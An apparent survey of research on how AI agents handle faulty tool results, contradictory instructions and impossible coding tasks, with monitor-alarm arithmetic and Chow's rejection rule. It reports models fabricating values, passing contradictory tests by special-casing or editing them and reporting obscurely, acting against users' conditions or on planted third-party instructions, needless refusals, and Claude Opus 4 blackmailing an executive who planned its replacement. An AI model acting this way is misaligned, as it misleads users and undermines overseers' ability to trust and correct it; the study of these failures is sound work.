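A doubtful tone doesn't reliably show that an agent will act on an implausible result. Zhang and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-7B used more hedging words in its first step, the run was more likely to fail, with the agent following the misleading evidence despite sounding uncertain.

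In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler case, in which the tool returns nothing usable. They asked for exact values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and made every call fail. Some calls returned an error, and others returned "ok" but with the value missing, out of date or garbled, as in a balance of "#Zx!!".

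The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a dishonest response in 14.10% of 688 cases. By the definition used, it either stated a value without a warning or refused for a false reason, such as claiming that it had no access to account balances. What the tool reported about its own status made nearly all the difference:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error or a timeout, reported as such | 0.0% |
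| "ok", with the value cut off | 3.5% |
| "ok", with no data | 8.1% |
| "ok", without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| "ok", with out-of-date or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| "ok", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "ok", with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

The model reported failures accurately when the tool's output stated them explicitly, and did worst when something else appeared where the answer should have been. The highest fabrication rate may overstate the harm, because an agent that tells a user the balance is "[REDACTED]" counts as fabricating. That would mislead few users and is much less harmful than a made-up balance of $4,182.30.

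Sethi and colleagues checked the standard instructions in nine widely used agent frameworks and found none that specified what to do when a tool fails. The instructions from one of them, CrewAI, led to dishonest responses in 24.67% of cases, although the test procedure was slightly different.

### Changing the action

*AGENTABSTAIN* measures whether agents hold back when they should. Liu and colleagues wrote 263 tasks, each in two versions that differ in a single detail. The agent should act in one version and abstain in the other, where that detail makes acting wrong.

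An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, which stops it from scoring well by being timid. If it always refuses, it fails every version in which it should act, and its paired score is zero. An agent that always acts also scores zero. Suppose an agent ignores the task and abstains at random with probability p. It passes a pair with probability

p(1 − p),

which is at most 25%, when p is one half.

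Across 17 models, the average paired score was 45.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 59.5%. Agents passed 80.6% of the versions that called for action but only 59.1% of those that called for restraint. A model that passed the action version of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to pass the restraint version.

Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories, with an average paired score of 28%. In one example, a user asks for a briefing from a document that should be the approved 2024 draft. The file's data gives 2024, but the official registry gives 2025. The agent has to compare the two years and then stop.

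Some models handled tool failures much better than conflicting evidence. Among pairs in which GPT-5 had passed the acting version, it held back in every case where a necessary tool had failed, but in only 37.7% of cases with conflicting evidence. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 100% and 27.7%. As in the study of fabricated values, these models did far better when a tool reported the problem than when they had to infer it.

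Agents sometimes continue even after a tool returns an error. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a trip only if the traveller's identity check succeeded, but the tool for that check always returned an error. Liu and colleagues describe how seven models responded, and five of them cancelled the trip. GPT-5.5 tried the check five times and then cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 never called the required tool and instead did its own check using the account record.

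Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the user's conditions for the replacement contradicted each other, too late to save the booking. Liu and colleagues use the term post-hoc abstention for cases where an agent objects only after acting. These cases made up only 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have held back, but they are the most worrying outcome because a user who reads the refusal may assume that the agent took no action.

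Other failures were less harmful. In 17.8% of the runs, the agent didn't take the harmful action but also didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. In a few more, the user avoided harm only by luck. Three models read the balance of a personal bank account and then tried to send $5 million from it, an impossible combination because the balance was far too small. Only the simulated bank's refusal stopped them.

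### Seen but not noticed

Three of the categories, including conflicting evidence, have problems that appear only once the agent starts using its tools. Liu and colleagues traced 1,637 runs of this kind to find when the problem first appeared in a tool return:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent abstained | 62.6% |
| The problem had appeared, and the agent went ahead | 27.6% |
| The problem never appeared in a return | 8.6% |
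| The agent acted before the problem appeared | 1.2% |

In 74% of the failures, evidence of the problem had already appeared in the agent's input. Liu and colleagues conclude that most failures are due to a lack of compliance rather than a lack of awareness, but the measurement doesn't establish this, because an agent can receive two incompatible numbers without comparing them.

This may be what happened with the location log. Liu and colleagues name ten models they tried on it, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.5, and none worked out that the two positions were too far apart for a walker. Some used a tool called a wellness-evidence check, which compared only the times. Gemini 3 Flash then told the user that the timestamps were verified and "in full alignment", which was true but had nothing to do with the distance.

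Other agents explained the second position with phrases such as "likely in transit". Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the agents raised no concern. The explanation may be right, but it was a guess about the user's day, and the agents presented it as part of a finished report.

The models more likely skipped this check because nothing in the task prompted it than because they couldn't do it. The user had asked about heart-rate peaks, and the distance between two points became relevant only if the agent thought to calculate it. The arithmetic is easy for any of the models, and one task isn't enough to show that language models can't do this kind of check.

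### What the remedies gained and cost

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Yang and colleagues tried three such instructions on six models. Each cell of the table gives accuracy with correct returns, then the adoption rate for plausible errors, both in percent. A good remedy keeps accuracy high and lowers the adoption rate.

| Instruction | Web search | Summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
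| None | 94.2 / 75.4 | 68.1 / 39.0 | 99.8 / 40.2 |
| Compare returns with what you know | 90.9 / 67.6 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 100.0 / 31.2 |
| Verify conflicting returns with more tool calls | 94.2 / 70.0 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 |
| Report conflicts and explain your answer | 93.3 / 72.0 | 66.4 / 38.0 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

Telling agents to compare tool results with their own knowledge reduced their acceptance of wrong results most for search and summaries, but it also made them reject some correct ones. Verification barely reduced accuracy, so it is probably the better default. Even with verification, 70% of the search errors remained, which is unsurprising because every new search repeated the same error.

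Verification could have worked better with the code tool, because the fault was easy to expose. The tool multiplied every number in its output by the same factor. If the factor was 1.5, an agent that asked the tool to print 2 would have got 3. Laboratories routinely test instruments on known values, and an agent can do the same with any tool that accepts a question whose answer the agent already knows.

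Labels on the search results had little effect on adoption. Adoption was 72.2% when a label named Reuters as the source and 72.0% when it named Reddit. A label of "Low" reliability reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%.

Extra training gave mixed results on three open-weight models. The most consistent method was to train each model on pairs of responses to the same bad return, so that it preferred the response that resisted. This reduced adoption of bad returns by 1.1 to 4.7 percentage points, but it also reduced accuracy with correct returns by 0.3 to 1.7 points. Training on successful examples, including some in which the agent had resisted a bad return, increased adoption in two of the three models.

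Yang and colleagues also added the average internal difference between good and bad returns to the model's activations during each run of the code task. A small amount helped one Qwen model reject more errors and give more correct answers. The other two models also rejected more errors but didn't gain nearly as much accuracy. At the strongest setting, all three models did worse even when the tool was right.

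Rejecting a wrong result helps only if the agent has something better to use instead. Zhang and colleagues tested a check that repeated each query and accepted the result only if the answers were consistent enough. With Qwen2.5-7B and frequent corruption, the check rejected nearly all the bad results, but the final answers improved only a little because the agent had to rely on its own memory. With Llama 3.1, the check made the final answers worse. The Schiaparelli lander also had nothing better to use if it rejected a wrong result.

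When an honest report of failure is good enough, the remedy can be very simple. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence that required the model to write whether retrieval was OK or FAILED before it answered. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 cases, 92 improved and one got worse. A program can also read the status line and alert someone. The line probably works because it makes the agent judge the return before answering and gives it an acceptable alternative to supplying a value. But these returns were visibly unusable. If the return were a wrong balance that looked normal, the model would probably judge the retrieval OK and report that.

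General instructions to hold back are riskier, because some agents already hold back when they should act. Liu and colleagues told three models to check each request before acting, and to refuse or ask if anything was unclear, contradictory or impossible with their tools.

| Model | Paired score, before and after | Needless abstention, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% → 62.9% | 5.4% → 11.5% |
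| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% → 58.2% | 7.6% → 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% → 51.2% | 18.8% → 40.7% |

The instruction made a large difference to the two models that had been too ready to act. Claude Opus 4.7 had been fairly balanced, but with the same instruction it refused or questioned two in five of the tasks it should simply have done. Before adding the instruction, a developer would need to measure how often their model acts when it shouldn't and how often it refuses or questions tasks it should do.

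### When an agent concludes that it is being tested

An agent that finds an impossible input may also conclude that someone planted it, as was the case in the experiments above. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models can tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 92%. Both models and people did better with transcripts of agents at work than with ordinary chats.

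Models sometimes say, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model did so in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, and that it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study, Claude Opus 4 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it, and the researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. These figures alone don't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, but *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming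 Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found causal evidence that awareness of a test reduces covert rule-breaking and that unawareness increases it.

Models in these studies became more careful when they judged a scene to be unreal. But the studies measured misconduct, where a model that suspects a test can easily guess which behaviour the testers want. The desired behaviour is less obvious when a tool returns a wrong number. An agent that suspects a test might look harder for the planted error, or it might decide that no real person depends on the answer and finish the exercise as set. If suspicion makes agents look harder, tests with obvious impossibilities will overstate how well they handle real faults.

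The agent also can't decide what to do with the input from this suspicion alone. Asking about the 7 km jump does almost no harm if researchers invented the log, but ignoring the jump is harmless only if they did.

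## Contradictory instructions and tasks that cannot be done

When two entries in a location log conflict, at least one of them is false. Instructions are neither true nor false, so two of them can conflict without any error to find. Someone then has to decide which instruction to give up, and agents often make that decision without telling anyone.

Researchers have studied this most closely in programming, where a computer can check whether a program meets a requirement. Suppose a task asks for a function f that squares a number. One test demands f(2) = 4, and another demands f(2) = 5. The function x² passes the first test, and x² + 1 passes the second. But a function gives only one output for each input, so passing both would require 4 to equal 5. Logicians call a set of requirements satisfiable if something could meet all of them, and unsatisfiable if nothing could. A coding task is contradictory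 when its requirements are unsatisfiable, that is, when

no program f both meets the description and passes the tests.

Deleting the test that requires 4 doesn't make this task possible, because the description still requires f(2) to be 4 and the remaining test requires 5. But a program can now pass every test, for example by returning 5 for 2 and squaring every other number. An agent that writes this program can truthfully report that all tests pass, even though the program doesn't match the description.

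Comparing requirements two at a time can miss a contradiction. A traveller may want a flight that is nonstop, costs less than $300 and leaves before noon. The airline may have flights that meet any two of these conditions but none that meets all three. Giving up any one condition would make the request possible but, as with Reiter's conflict sets, logic alone doesn't show which one to give up.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

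*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses contradictory tasks to measure how often agents take shortcuts. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of bugs in real software projects. A language model altered the tests by either replacing a single expected value, such as 4 with 5 (a one-off change), or keeping the original test and adding one that contradicts it (a conflicting change). For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test on the known correct solution and on the unrepaired code, and discarded the task if either passed.

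The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions were to leave the tests unchanged and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. Since no correct program can pass, every pass counts as a shortcut, and the ideal score is zero. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks from SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench.

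The agents edited the tests, changed how the program compares values, made the program return different answers to the same call at different times, or treated the tested input as a special case. A special case is enough to pass a one-off task but not a conflicting one, where two tests require different answers to the same call. This may be why GPT-5 passed fewer of the conflicting tasks. The agents don't seem to take shortcuts because a task is difficult, since they took more of them on tasks that were easier in their original form.

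Another fault in some of the altered SWE-bench tasks was that the alteration had broken the test file itself. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that used the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones for this reason. Broken test files could bias the scores in either direction. An agent that repairs one may be counted as having taken a shortcut, while an agent that would have used a special case may not be counted, because it can't pass tests that don't run.

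### Stricter instructions and a way out

On LiveCodeBench, the pass rate on conflicting tasks depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. GPT-5 passed 92% of these tasks under the loosest prompt, which told the agent to follow the description and pass all tests. Removing the words about passing all tests barely lowered the rate. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw and not shape the code to fit it. This prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 1% and reduced the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, from over 85% to 33%.

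On SWE-bench, the effect was much smaller. A strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate on conflicting tasks from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. One reason may be that an agent told to stop had no real way to do so. After each failed submission, the software reported the failed tests and prompted the agent to try again, until a fixed number of turns had passed.

Zhong and colleagues therefore let an agent that found an error in the task submit a set phrase, which flagged it for a human and ended the run at once. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. The flag gave these agents an acceptable alternative to a pass, much as the status line did for agents whose tools had failed. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so a developer can't assume that an agent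 will use the flag just because it's available.

Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero for every model, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write code that special-cased them.

### Newer models and what they report

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Ozer and Nti gave seven newer models 20 small tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the description. In one task, the program had to recognize palindromes regardless of case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers instructed the agent to follow the description and not to edit the tests, and told it that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model did 120 runs.

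| Model | Runs with a shortcut | Of these, runs whose report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

In 97% of the runs where an agent took such a shortcut, it recognized in its reasoning that the test and the description conflicted, but only 30% of the final reports explained this clearly. Others mentioned it in words few users would understand. In a temperature conversion task, for example, a test wrongly required 100°C to equal 210°F. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a special case for it and reported that the program "preserves the test suite's explicit 100°C calibration expectation". Kimi K3 took shortcuts as often as Qwen3.7-Plus but usually told the user, who could then correct the test.

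The two Claude models' perfect record did not hold on another set of tasks. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 180 contradictory tasks from LiveCodeBench. Sonnet passed 39 (21.7%), all of them one-off tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8%. The tasks and instructions differed between the two studies, and Ghosh allowed agents to edit the tests, though none of the shortcuts left an edited test behind. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, likewise believes that rates of cheating depend partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the task.

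Ghosh also found that disclosure depended on whether the models were asked for a final report. When asked, the three Claude models tested disclosed the special case in all 55 runs that contained one. Before that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 runs, but they had mostly written no text to the user because the session ended as soon as a submission passed. Asking for a report takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile with these models. It would be less reliable with Gemini 3.6 Flash, which never clearly explained a conflict in Ozer and Nti's study even though it had to submit a report.

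The behaviour may be part of a wider tendency. *Why do models task game*, an Alignment Forum post, reports that models which cheat more often as agents also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. The correlation could also come from something else, such as the priorities of the companies that trained the models.

### Proving the conflict before the agent starts

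An operator could avoid the problem by finding contradictory tasks before any agent works on them. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, built a system that tries to prove that a task is contradictory. It uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and works in four steps:

1. Specification. One agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a function in Lean.
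2. Tests. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, with instructions not to correct or judge them.
3. Connection. A third agent writes code that runs the specification on each tested input and compares the output with the value that the test demands. If the specification can't represent the tested situation, this code has to return "unsupported".
4. Proof. Lean checks by computation that every test has a connection and that at least one comparison fails.

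The first agent can't see the tests because it might copy their errors into the specification, and the conflict would then disappear.

One of the tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The description requires years to appear with four digits, so year 1 should appear as 0001. The altered test demands 001. The two formal requirements are

specification: f(1) = "0001"
test: f(1) = "001"

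and the two strings differ, so no f can meet both. This is the same contradiction as f(2) = 4 and f(2) = 5, and checking the proof takes no more insight than comparing the strings. The hard part is writing formal versions that match the originals. Another specification, for reading dates on the web, ran to 192 lines.

If SpecGuard can't complete a proof, it can still report a conflict when running the specification gives a different result from the one the test requires. Otherwise, it returns "no conflict" or "inconclusive". Biyani and Dvijotham compared it with a model judge, which read the code and tests and gave a majority verdict from five attempts. Both ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 349 altered SWE-bench tasks. The last row covers the original versions of these tasks.

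| Result | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflict proved (part of the row above) | 51.1% | – |
| Conflict missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarm on an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's miss rate is much lower because it marks some tasks "inconclusive" instead of clearing them. The judge could also have returned "inconclusive", but its majority verdict never did, so it cleared every contradictory task that it failed to detect. An operator can ask a person to read SpecGuard's inconclusive tasks first. Holding back all of them, together with the detected conflicts, would stop about 92% of the contradictory tasks and about 24% of the sound ones.

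The results also depend on the model. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard detected 72.8% of the conflicts and had a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. The share with a proof varied little across the four models tested, from 47.0% to 51.1%.

Some inconclusive results are correct. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned something that the description doesn't mention. One description was about the dimensions of stacked matrices, but the altered test changed an entry in a matrix product from 6 to 8. Multiplying the matrices shows that 8 is wrong, but SpecGuard takes the intended behaviour from the description, which doesn't cover multiplication, so it had nothing to compare the 8 with.

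Other cases failed because the two formal versions didn't fit together. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 99 wrong verdicts and traced 69% of them to the connecting code, and none to Lean's proof checking. When the second agent received both the original and the altered tests, the share of conflicts that GPT-5.6 Sol could prove rose from 51.1% to 67.0%. Many projects keep old versions of their tests, so an operator could often supply both.

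### What the proof does not cover

A SpecGuard proof establishes that no program can satisfy both the formal specification and the formal tests. The proof applies to the original task only if the specification matches the description, the formal tests match the real ones, and the connecting code preserves the situation that each test sets up. Lean checks none of these conditions. If the first agent misreads a request for four-digit years as one for two-digit years, it can produce a valid proof that a feasible task is impossible.

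Someone with experience in Lean audited 60 of the proved conflicts for Biyani and Dvijotham, and judged 52 faithful to the task, 2 weak and 6 spurious. The auditor judged all 30 proofs from the two Claude models faithful. Kimi K3 produced 4 of the spurious ones and GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other 2.

A proof can be empty even when the verdict is right. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, the altered test required an error message where the description called for none. The formal specification could not represent an error, so the connecting code returned "false" without checking what the test required. Lean accepted the proof, but would have accepted the same proof for any test.

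SpecGuard also assumes that the description is right. This is true by construction in the benchmark, which changes only the tests. In a real project, the description may be out of date and the test may record a later decision. The proof would still correctly show a conflict, but it would give no reason to keep the description and change the test.

Biyani and Dvijotham also tried the system, using GPT-5.6 Sol, on 22 contradictory tests that people had reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It found nine of the conflicts, eight of them with a proof, missed one, and was inconclusive on the other 12. This suggests that inconclusive results would be common in real projects. We can't estimate from this trial how often the system would raise a false alarm in those projects, because all 22 conflicts were genuine.

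### Contradictions in ordinary requests

Most instructions have no tests to translate into Lean. For *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 detailed requests in plain language for emails, stories, plans and other texts, and added between one and six contradictions to each. One email, for example, had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

When He and colleagues asked models whether a request contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 87.3%. Always answering yes would score about 67% on an evenly balanced set. When the models received only the request, they mostly carried it out as well as they could. With one or two conflicts in the request, GPT-4o gave no warning in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the six models in this test, alerted the user in 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in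 36%, and in the other 9% it chose a solution itself and told the user.

As with the location log, the models may have missed the conflict because nothing prompted them to compare the two numbers. The coding experiments are stronger evidence that agents can notice a conflict and not report it, because those agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning.

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with conflicting roles. They assigned a model two opposed personalities at once, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. One of the eight pairs combined a bold risk-taker with a cautious avoider of risk. They then either made an ordinary request, such as asking whether to bet a day's income on the horses, or asked the model directly whether the two roles were compatible.

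| Response | Asked about compatibility | Given an ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| States that the roles are incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| Mentions only a tension | 63% | 43% |
| Mentions neither | 4% | 50% |

The answers to the direct question mentioned the conflict in some form 96% of the time, compared with half the time for ordinary requests. Only a third of the answers to the direct question called the roles incompatible, which is understandable, because a person can be bold in some matters and cautious in others. On some requests, both roles may also lead to the same advice, leaving little to disclose.

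Failing to disclose the conflict matters more when the answer favours one side. When models were assigned both roles, 45% of the answers followed one role and ignored the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, but 35% of those still favoured one role. When a model had to be both buyer and seller, 62% of its compromises favoured the buyer. Someone reading only the answer would have no sign that the model had put the buyer's instructions ahead of the seller's. The study used five small to medium-sized models, and stronger ones may disclose more.

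Telling models to look for conflicts can also make them question sound requests. He and colleagues added a prompt that told four models to check each request and ask for clarification if it contained a contradiction. GPT-4o then asked about 96% of the contradictory requests, up from 1%, but also about 40% of the sound ones. Across the four models, the rate of needless questions on sound requests ranged from 22% to 53%. Agents in *AGENTABSTAIN* showed the same side effect when they received a general instruction to be careful.

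### When authority can settle a conflict

An agent doesn't need to ask about a conflict if it knows which instruction takes priority. It can go through the instructions from the highest priority to the lowest, keep each one that is compatible with those already kept, and drop the rest. If the description ranks above the tests, the agent keeps the description's rule that f squares its input and the test f(2) = 4, and drops the test f(2) = 5.

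Ozer and Nti's study suggests that telling an agent clearly which input takes priority can work very well. In one sentence added to the instructions, they told the agent that the description took priority over a contradictory test, that it should leave such a test failing and explain the conflict, and that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. With that sentence, none of the seven models took a shortcut in 280 runs, and 279 of the reports mentioned the conflict. Without it, the five models that took shortcuts had done so in 88% of comparable runs.

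The sentence combined a ranking, an instruction to report and permission to fail, so the study can't show which part mattered most. Zhong and colleagues' strict prompt for SWE-bench also included instructions for handling a flawed test, but GPT-5 still passed 54% of the conflicting tasks. Those tasks were much larger, and the model was older. It is still unknown whether one sentence would be enough for a newer agent in a large project.

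Developers have tried to build a general ranking of instructions, known as an instruction hierarchy, into their models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. Early hierarchies had fewer than five levels, but as *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, an agent may also receive input from other agents, company databases and sensors. A newer benchmark therefore tests models on up to 12 levels, each with its own stated priority.

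Models don't reliably follow such rankings, and the order of the instructions can matter more than their source. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models the same conflicting instructions in different arrangements. When two conflicting instructions were in one message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, the share was only 23% to 63%. By contrast, a study by He and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow the later requirement within a single request. Different models and tasks may explain the disagreement, but the favored position had no special authority in either study. Laddha and colleagues also found that at most 2.92% of the replies flagged the conflict or hedged.

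Ranking sources is also not enough, because a source usually has authority over only certain matters. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that an agent should rank only instructions from sources that may direct the particular action at that time. A manager may be entitled to choose a hotel but not to raise the company's spending limit, however recent or firm the instruction. The agent can apply the limit without asking anyone.

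Some messages have no authority over the task. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested how agents respond when they come across instructions from someone other than the person who set the task. The correct response was to finish the original task or to stop and explain why. GPT-6 Astra finished the task as written in 65.0% of the runs in which it read such a message, but in 29.4% it acted on the message and reported success. Gemini 3.8 Flash acted on the message and reported success in 72.4%. No model stopped and explained in more than 5.8% of runs. The agents were told never to ask for confirmation, so the experiments don't show how often they would otherwise have asked.

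### When the agent should ask

Comparing authority doesn't settle a contradiction when one person gives both instructions. A user who asks for an email with exactly five sentences and at least ten has full authority over both numbers, and only that user knows which one is a mistake. The same applies to an operator who assigns a model the roles of both buyer and seller. A fixed rule, such as following the later instruction, would produce an answer, but that answer would be a guess about what the person wants.

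Sometimes one of the two instructions is clearly more specific. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had a general instruction to be resourceful and a specific instruction not to install a certain tool. After reading a forwarded message that made the general instruction more prominent, the agent installed the tool anyway. It didn't need to ask which instruction applied, because someone who forbids a particular installation has already decided that resourcefulness doesn't extend to it. The study recommends enforcing such prohibitions in software, so that they don't depend on how the agent weighs the two instructions.

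A question is also useful when the higher-ranking instruction may be wrong. Suppose a description asks for four-digit years, but the test reflects a later decision to use two digits. An agent that follows the description without reporting the conflict will deliver the wrong program. If it also reports the failing test, someone can correct the description. The agent can apply the ranking first and report afterwards when the work is easy to change, but it has to report first if the action is hard to undo, like the flight cancellations in *AGENTABSTAIN*.

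## When an alarm is worth stopping for

Stopping to ask takes someone's time, and if bad inputs are rare, most of the questions will be needless. Whether an agent should stop for an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one in 1,000 of an agent's steps has a bad input. A monitor detects 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy steps. Over 100,000 steps, the results would be:

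| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad input | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good input | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The probability that an alarm is real is

90 ÷ (90 + 999) = 8.3%.

A 1% false alarm rate means that 1% of healthy steps set off an alarm. With 999 healthy steps for every bad one, that is about ten false alarms per bad step, so far fewer than 99% of alarms are real.

A more sensitive monitor would hardly help. Even if it caught every bad input, only 9.1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of healthy steps instead would raise the share of real alarms to 47%.

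A second check can have a similar effect. Suppose it runs only after an alarm, has the same error rates as the first check, and makes its errors independently. It would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of the confirmed alarms would be real, but the agent would miss nine more faults. The second check adds much less if both checks rely on the same faulty tool.

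False alarms also add up over a run. If each healthy step has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%.

The monitor would therefore interrupt about two in five healthy runs. To keep that to one in 20, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per step, or set the threshold per run, as Dubey did. In practice, false alarms may cluster, for example in runs that use a tool with an unusual format. Fewer runs would then be interrupted, but some would be interrupted many times.

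*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about programs that look for break-ins on computer networks. The base rate is how common something is before anyone runs a test, and the fallacy is to ignore it. Axelsson assumed a small network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so only 20 records in a million are evidence of an intrusion.

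Even if the detector caught all 20, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach the lower rate and still catch most intrusions. The figures for the network are assumptions, but the conclusion holds wherever intrusions are this rare.

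An alarm that is probably false can still be useful. In the table, an alarm raises the probability of a bad input from 0.1% to 8.3%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.01%. Whether 8.3% is enough to justify stopping depends on how the harm from acting on a bad input compares with the harm from stopping unnecessarily.

### The cost of stopping and the cost of going on

Let p be the probability that an input is bad, C the cost of a needless stop, and L the cost of acting on a bad input. To keep things simple, assume that stopping for a real fault costs nothing. Stopping then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and going on has an expected cost of pL. Stopping is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

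p > C ÷ (C + L).

Suppose an agent copies a figure from a tool return into a draft report. A needless question costs $5 of someone's time, and correcting a wrong figure later costs $10. The threshold for stopping is therefore a 5 ÷ 15, or 33%, chance that the alarm is real. An alarm with an 8.3% chance is well below that, so the agent should carry on, perhaps with a note beside the figure.

Now suppose the agent is about to pay $10,000 into an account whose number came from the same tool, and the bank can't recall the payment. A needless question still costs $5, but the threshold is 5 ÷ 10,005, or 0.05%. The probability of a problem given the same weak alarm is more than 150 times that threshold, so the agent should stop.

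The average cost per action shows what the monitor is worth in each case:

| Policy | Draft report | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop | $0.01 | $10.00 |
| Always stop | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Stop when there is an alarm | $0.05 | $1.05 |

For the draft, the best policy is to ignore the monitor. For the payment, the monitor is useful mainly when it raises no alarm. Without a monitor, the 0.1% chance of a bad account number is already above the threshold, so someone should check every payment. When the monitor stays silent, the chance falls to 0.01%, and the agent can pay without asking.

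A monitor that uses one threshold for every action will stop the agent too often before harmless actions or too rarely before harmful ones. It would be better if the monitor reported a probability and the program that controls the agent's tools compared it with a threshold for the next action. The chi-squared method for physical sensors sets its threshold from the false-alarm rate alone, so it leaves this comparison to the operator.

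### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on the same problem in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters, such as numerals in magnetic ink on bank cheques. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, and the machine could name a character or reject it. In a 1957 paper, which Agrawala (1977) included in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, Chow assigned a loss to each error, rejection and correct reading, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Different errors can have different losses, because reading a 4 as an asterisk, for example, may be less serious than reading it as a 9.

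Chow returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gives the best rejection rule and the general relation between errors and rejections. Under this rule, now called Chow's rule, a system should reject a case when the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the loss from rejecting (*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, 2025).

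Suppose an error costs 1, a rejection costs 0.2, and there are only two possible answers. The system gives the first answer if its probability is above 0.8, gives the second if the first has a probability below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. (If rejection cost more than 0.5, tossing a coin would be cheaper.)

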